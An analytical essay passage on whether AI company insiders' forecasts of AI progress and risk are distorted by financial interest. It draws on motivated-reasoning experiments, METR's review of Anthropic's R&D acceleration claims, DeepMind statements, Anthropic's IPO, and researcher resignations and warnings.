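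However, people familiar with a bias can sometimes estimate its size. Schwardmann and colleagues asked tournament judges to predict how far apart the two sides' beliefs would be. At the online tournaments, the judges predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, while the actual gap was 7.8, and they were almost exactly right about the gap in confidence. They had watched many debates between people arguing sides they hadn't chosen, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI executives.

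### How people react to origin explanations

Any correction also depends on how people judge explanations of where a belief came from. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested this in five experiments in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*. In the first, participants read about Michael, who learns that a certain brain region was active when he stated a belief, such as that there is a God. They thought he should become more confident when they read that the region is associated with true beliefs, and less confident when they read that it is associated with false ones. These judgments fit the probabilistic test of debunking well.

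But participants also thought that Michael should become more confident when the region was merely associated with beliefs on that subject. In a later experiment, participants thought he should become more confident if they read that the brain activity reflected a system "doing what it evolved to do", and less confident if they read that it reflected a defect. Nothing they read connected the system's purpose with the truth, so people seem to assume that a mind that works properly is reliable. Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference.

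This shortcut could mislead people about conflicts of interest, because the biased law students, auditors and debaters had nothing wrong with them. People normally persuade themselves that their own side is right. Listeners may therefore react too strongly when a critic calls an AI company a cult, which suggests a defect, and too weakly when they learn that its staff have ordinary loyalties and large bonuses. Plunkett and colleagues did not test explanations based on money or wishful thinking, so this is only a plausible extension of their results.

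Their final experiment looked at how people's own beliefs affect their reactions. The 539 participants read about a supposed discovery that linked either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity. They then said, among other things, whether they would accept the finding and whether another team should replicate it first. Atheists were more sceptical of the finding when it linked atheism to abnormal activity than when it linked it to normal activity. When the finding was about belief in God, they were more sceptical if it linked that belief to normal activity. Theists' answers leaned the same way, but the differences were not statistically significant.

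How readily atheists accepted the explanation depended on whose belief it threatened. The experiment did not measure whether they would give up atheism if they accepted it. The same double standard could arise over AI. A researcher who expects AGI soon might want several replications before believing that owning shares distorts forecasts, while a sceptic might accept the first study to find this. Their positions might reverse for a study of how academic reputations distort forecasts.

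### Applying this to AI forecasts

The experiments make it plausible that working for an AI company makes people sincerely expect faster progress, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The participants had a role for minutes or hours, while a founder may have had one for ten years, with a fortune at stake. On the other hand, students and debaters who guessed badly lost at most a small prize or some points towards a grade, whereas a company that buys chips for a boom that doesn't come can go bankrupt.

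Most of the experiments also gave both sides the same information, to isolate the bias. But AI insiders have better information than outsiders. In the earlier example of an insider whose access made her right 75% of the time, her "yes" was stronger evidence than a disinterested outsider's if her k was below about 0.43. With a k of 0.3, she would still be the better guide, despite her bias.

Telling people about their bias is unlikely to remove it. Babcock and colleagues report that people who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

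A ministry could try the same thing by asking an AI company for the best reasons to think its forecast is too early. But the students had no investors who might read their lists, and a company could easily list only weaknesses that do it no harm. The exercise might work better if the company's engineers wrote their lists privately, before anyone drafted the official answer.

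## What insiders say when their interests change

Experimenters randomly assigned the law students and debaters, but nobody randomly assigns AI researchers to companies. Insiders do, however, change employers, speak to new audiences and acquire shares they can sell. If their interests explain what they say, their statements should change when their interests do. To test this fairly, we have to judge the incentive explanation by what it would have predicted before the person spoke, because afterwards a critic can find a motive for almost any statement.

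### An argument for ending deference

In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, urged journalists, policymakers and everyone else to stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. They had four reasons:

- Record: industry leaders have predicted AI badly. For most of the previous decade they expected self-driving cars much too soon.
- Private information: companies see their own unreleased models, but rivals are close behind, so the advantage is worth a few months at most.
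- Expertise: universities have as much AI expertise as companies do, and extrapolating a trend doesn't take much of it.
- Commercial interest: insiders have reason to say what helps their company.

If the first three reasons are right, even an honest insider is a poor guide, and commercial interest hardly matters. But insiders' record looks less bad next to other people's, since company leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, while outside panels have tended to predict dates that were too late. The point about private information was reasonable in 2024, but the events of 2026 have weakened it.

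### Sutskever after OpenAI

Narayanan and colleagues give Ilya Sutskever as an example of commercial interest. He had reason to promote scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed money for ever larger clusters of chips. In 2024 he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less capital than its rivals. He then began to say that developers were running out of data for pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that he needed to convince investors that a company with less money could compete. They add that he talked about the shortage of data as if it were an epiphany, although people had been pointing it out for years.

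The incentive explanation fits this case well. Anyone who knew Sutskever was about to lose access to OpenAI's computers could have predicted that he would stop presenting computers as the key to everything.

But the evidence changed in the same months. The essay opens with reports by The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. Willison (2024), a software developer who admired the essay, noted that no big lab had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. A researcher with no financial interest might well have changed his message too. Suppose such a researcher had a 70% chance of doing so, and one whose message followed his financial interests had a 90% chance. Sutskever's change would then favour the view that his message followed his interests by only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1.

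People whose interests had stayed the same are more informative. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that industry insiders were starting to admit that models don't improve endlessly with more computing power and data. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, and Musk's xAI was raising $6 billion to buy 100,000 chips, so people at companies like these had strong reason to say the opposite. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI said in TIME that scaling alone might not be enough, because high-quality data was scarce in areas such as mathematics, but that this didn't mean progress would slow overall. Sutskever's new message was therefore close to what many people with other interests, or none, were saying. His interests may have made him say it more readily, but they aren't needed to explain it.

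His turn to big experiments in 2017 is ambiguous in the same way, because the technology had changed and OpenAI also needed chips. Telling the two causes apart would require a case where they would lead to different views, such as a researcher who moves to a richer company and then announces that scaling has stopped working.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested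 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

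Someone who expected Anthropic to follow its interests could have predicted either answer. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research, so it had a reason to report a number above 2. It also had a reason to stay below its own safety threshold, and it did. Critics who explain insiders' statements by money usually expect exaggeration, so they would have predicted the wrong direction in this case.

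METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed the company's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

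- Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.
- METR's overall judgment was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

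METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. People without shares in Anthropic looked at its private evidence, and most of them concluded that the speed of progress had roughly doubled. The exposure explanation predicts this result, and the review is close to an experiment in which outsiders are shown insiders' evidence. But METR's staff are not typical outsiders, because someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated is unlikely to apply for a job measuring them. They had also considered the possibility of such a speed-up before they arrived, since in May METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

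METR also depends on companies for future access, which should make it gentle with them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that October review. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, and METR quotes its explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Safety and profit were both reasons for secrecy, so the redactions don't show which mattered more to the company.

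Readers have to defer to METR about evidence they can't see, and many have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

The assessment also shows why private information can give insiders more than a few months' advantage. Suppose AI was advancing by one unit a year and an insider learns that it is now advancing by two. Over three years, she will expect six units where an outsider expects three. Her advantage grows with the length of the forecast, whereas the small advantage from seeing the next model early would stay the same size. She could still be wrong about whether the new pace will last.

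Some insiders' claims sound like hype but may not be. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems absurd if the company as a whole is only twice as fast. Cotra suggests how both figures could be right. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, doubling progress might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that labour would have to speed up very roughly 10 times. Her simple model could easily be wrong, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, the staff were answering colleagues rather than investors,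 which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety and security report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's new chief. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

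The incentive explanation would have predicted both statements, given their audiences. Someone who knew only that one came from a safety report and the other from a newspaper interview could probably have guessed which was more modest. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report invites questions about whether the company should slow down. In an interview, a new chief wants to impress investors and recruits, and Kavukcuoglu had a particular reason to, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab (Sina Tech, *Gemini为什么突然又行了？*, 2026).

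Both statements may still be true. If AI writes a lab's code but every new idea must wait for a training run, AI can contribute a great deal without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu also had newer evidence. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, beginning with Argon, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own. Google could settle much of this by publishing the same measurements for Neon, the last of the four, as it did for Argon.

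### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to register them in a filing, and buyers can sue if the filing is false or misleading. This should make it harder to exaggerate there than in an interview. In its filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed the threshold.

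In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The company's prospectus also acknowledged existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). People who regard such warnings as advertising might have expected Anthropic to leave them out of a document it could be sued over.

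That is some evidence that the warnings are at least partly sincere, but companies also have a legal reason to include them. Investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, but they have little reason to sue over one that it listed and that never came about, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. A prospectus is therefore a much better check on a company's boasts than on its warnings. The sentence about acceleration is hard to classify because a regulator may read it as a warning and an investor as a promise.

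On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees' shares now have a public price that changes by the minute. An employee's 10,000 shares were worth $830,000 at the offer price and about $970,000 at the end of the first day. Based on prices *Fortune* reported, they fell below $830,000 within a week and were worth about $1.2 million by 4 December. A newspaper story about unsafe models can now reduce the value of her shares the same afternoon.

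If the incentive explanation is right, employees who hold shares should criticise Anthropic in public less often over the coming year than they did before 19 November, and those who have sold their shares should become franker again. Departures will be harder to interpret. Companies usually make staff wait some months before selling shares, and people who have just become rich may resign because they can afford to, whatever they think of the technology.

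### People who resigned and people who spoke up

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. In his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was then planning to go public as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. If staff said only what served their financial interests, we would expect him to have kept quiet until then.

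Coxon gave up his salary and probably any shares he had not yet earned, and he made it harder to work again for the companies that most want his skills. He gained a large audience and the respect of people who share his fears. If he kept any Anthropic shares, criticizing the company was also against his financial interest. All this is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right, since the agents in the valuation experiment were sincere as well. His testimony is strongest on how the companies behave, which he saw for himself, and weaker on what superintelligence would do.

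By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was freer to criticise the company after giving up his senior position. But if the incentive explanation were right, we would have expected him to leave quietly, especially since his job was to explain to outsiders how OpenAI handles risk. He also knew unusually well how the company arrived at its safety claims. However, people who leave any employer unhappy may judge it harshly, and outsiders have little way to tell how much to allow for that.

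Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton left a company that was about to go public for METR, where his opinions are an advantage. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Several resignation statements in one month are therefore not fully independent evidence of when insiders became alarmed, though each person may have reached their view on their own.

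Two people who kept their jobs also responded to Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. He personally put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and lawyers usually want staff to say as little as possible between a filing and the sale of shares. The incentive explanation would therefore have predicted that he would stay silent or say something reassuring.

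Hubinger risked annoying his employer, but he kept his salary and shares. Frankness is probably also less risky at Anthropic than elsewhere, because the company has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety. And someone who leads alignment research benefits professionally if people think alignment is urgent. But there is little need to explain his figure by his job. As Nolan points out, machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey typically gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. His admission that there is no plan is more telling, because it reflects badly on his own field and company.

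Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so if shares mainly led people to play down danger, concern should fall with seniority. Marks's observation fits both the exposure explanation, because senior people see more, and the selection explanation, because people worried about AI founded Anthropic and hired its first staff. But it is one employee's impression, and nobody has published a survey to confirm it.

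More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Each employee risked little by signing, since a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of researchers. A slowdown that applies to every company also threatens the value of an employee's shares less than a pause at her company alone, and might even suit the companies in the lead.

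On 24 November, five days after the flotation, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. For employees with shares, this was probably a statement against interest, because a company can't sell a model it doesn't release, and OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A cynic might still call it advertising, since a model too powerful to release sounds impressive. The employees may also have given up less by speaking to a reporter than Coxon did by resigning, and they gained some chance of changing their companies' plans.

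### When the worried leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an appeal to researchers at those companies. In it he admits that he once played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says that ChatGPT ended it. His confession supports the incentive explanation, although his incentive was love of his work, not money. That incentive also led him to underestimate how soon dangerous AI might arrive, whereas most critics of insiders expect self-interest to make them predict early dates.

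Bengio has interests now too. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He tells his readers that it lacks time and "people like you". He also grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their information and resources.

If safety-minded staff follow his advice, the average opinion inside the companies will change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and 60 of them become worried if its models are dangerous, but 20 if the models are safe. Nine in ten of the worried researchers then leave.

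| | Models dangerous | Models safe |
|---|---|---|
| Worried before the departures | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Researchers who leave | 54 | 18 |
| Worried afterwards | 6 of 46 (13%) | 2 of 82 (2%) |

Before the departures, a randomly chosen researcher's statement that she isn't worried favours "safe" by 80% to 40%, or 2 to 1. Afterwards it favours "safe" by only about 1.1 to 1, because nearly everyone left is unworried in both cases. A listener who doesn't know about the departures will therefore be far more reassured by the company's staff than she should be. A worried researcher who stays becomes stronger evidence of danger, at about 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Most of the lost information is in the number who left, so a listener should count the departures, just as she should count the doubters a company turned away when hiring.

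Real departures would be less tidy. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who stayed because of "a kind of fatalism", believing the race would happen anyway and that they should make their own work as safe as possible. Such people are worried but may not say so, which makes silence inside a company even less reassuring. Those who leave can speak more freely, but within months they know less about the newest models. If colleagues influence one another, the researchers who remain may become calmer simply because the people who argued with them have gone.

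### Hype and reassurance

AI companies gain from hype when they address investors and from reassurance when they address regulators, so a critic can describe a forecast of rapid progress as hype, a denial of it as reassurance, a warning as advertising and silence as concealment. Since the critic would have found a motive whatever the company said, finding one is no evidence that a given statement is unreliable. Other people's motives are just as easy to find. Narayanan and Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil* three months before they told readers to stop deferring to insiders, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

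The two motives make a company's statements less informative in general, but the critic can't use them to dismiss only the statements she dislikes. She could instead make predictions in advance, such as reassurance in safety reports and hype in interviews. Suppose a company that follows its interests gives the predicted answer 90% of the time, and an honest one does so half the time. Each correct prediction then favours self-interest over honesty by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and three independent ones by about 5.8. A wrong prediction favours honesty by a factor of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which nearly cancels the three correct ones.

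By that standard, Google DeepMind's two statements and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" count as successes for a critic only if she had specified the audience. Hubinger's remarks before the flotation count as a failure if she predicted that staff would protect the share price. She could defend the prediction by saying that he was promoting his own field, but she would have needed to say so before he spoke.
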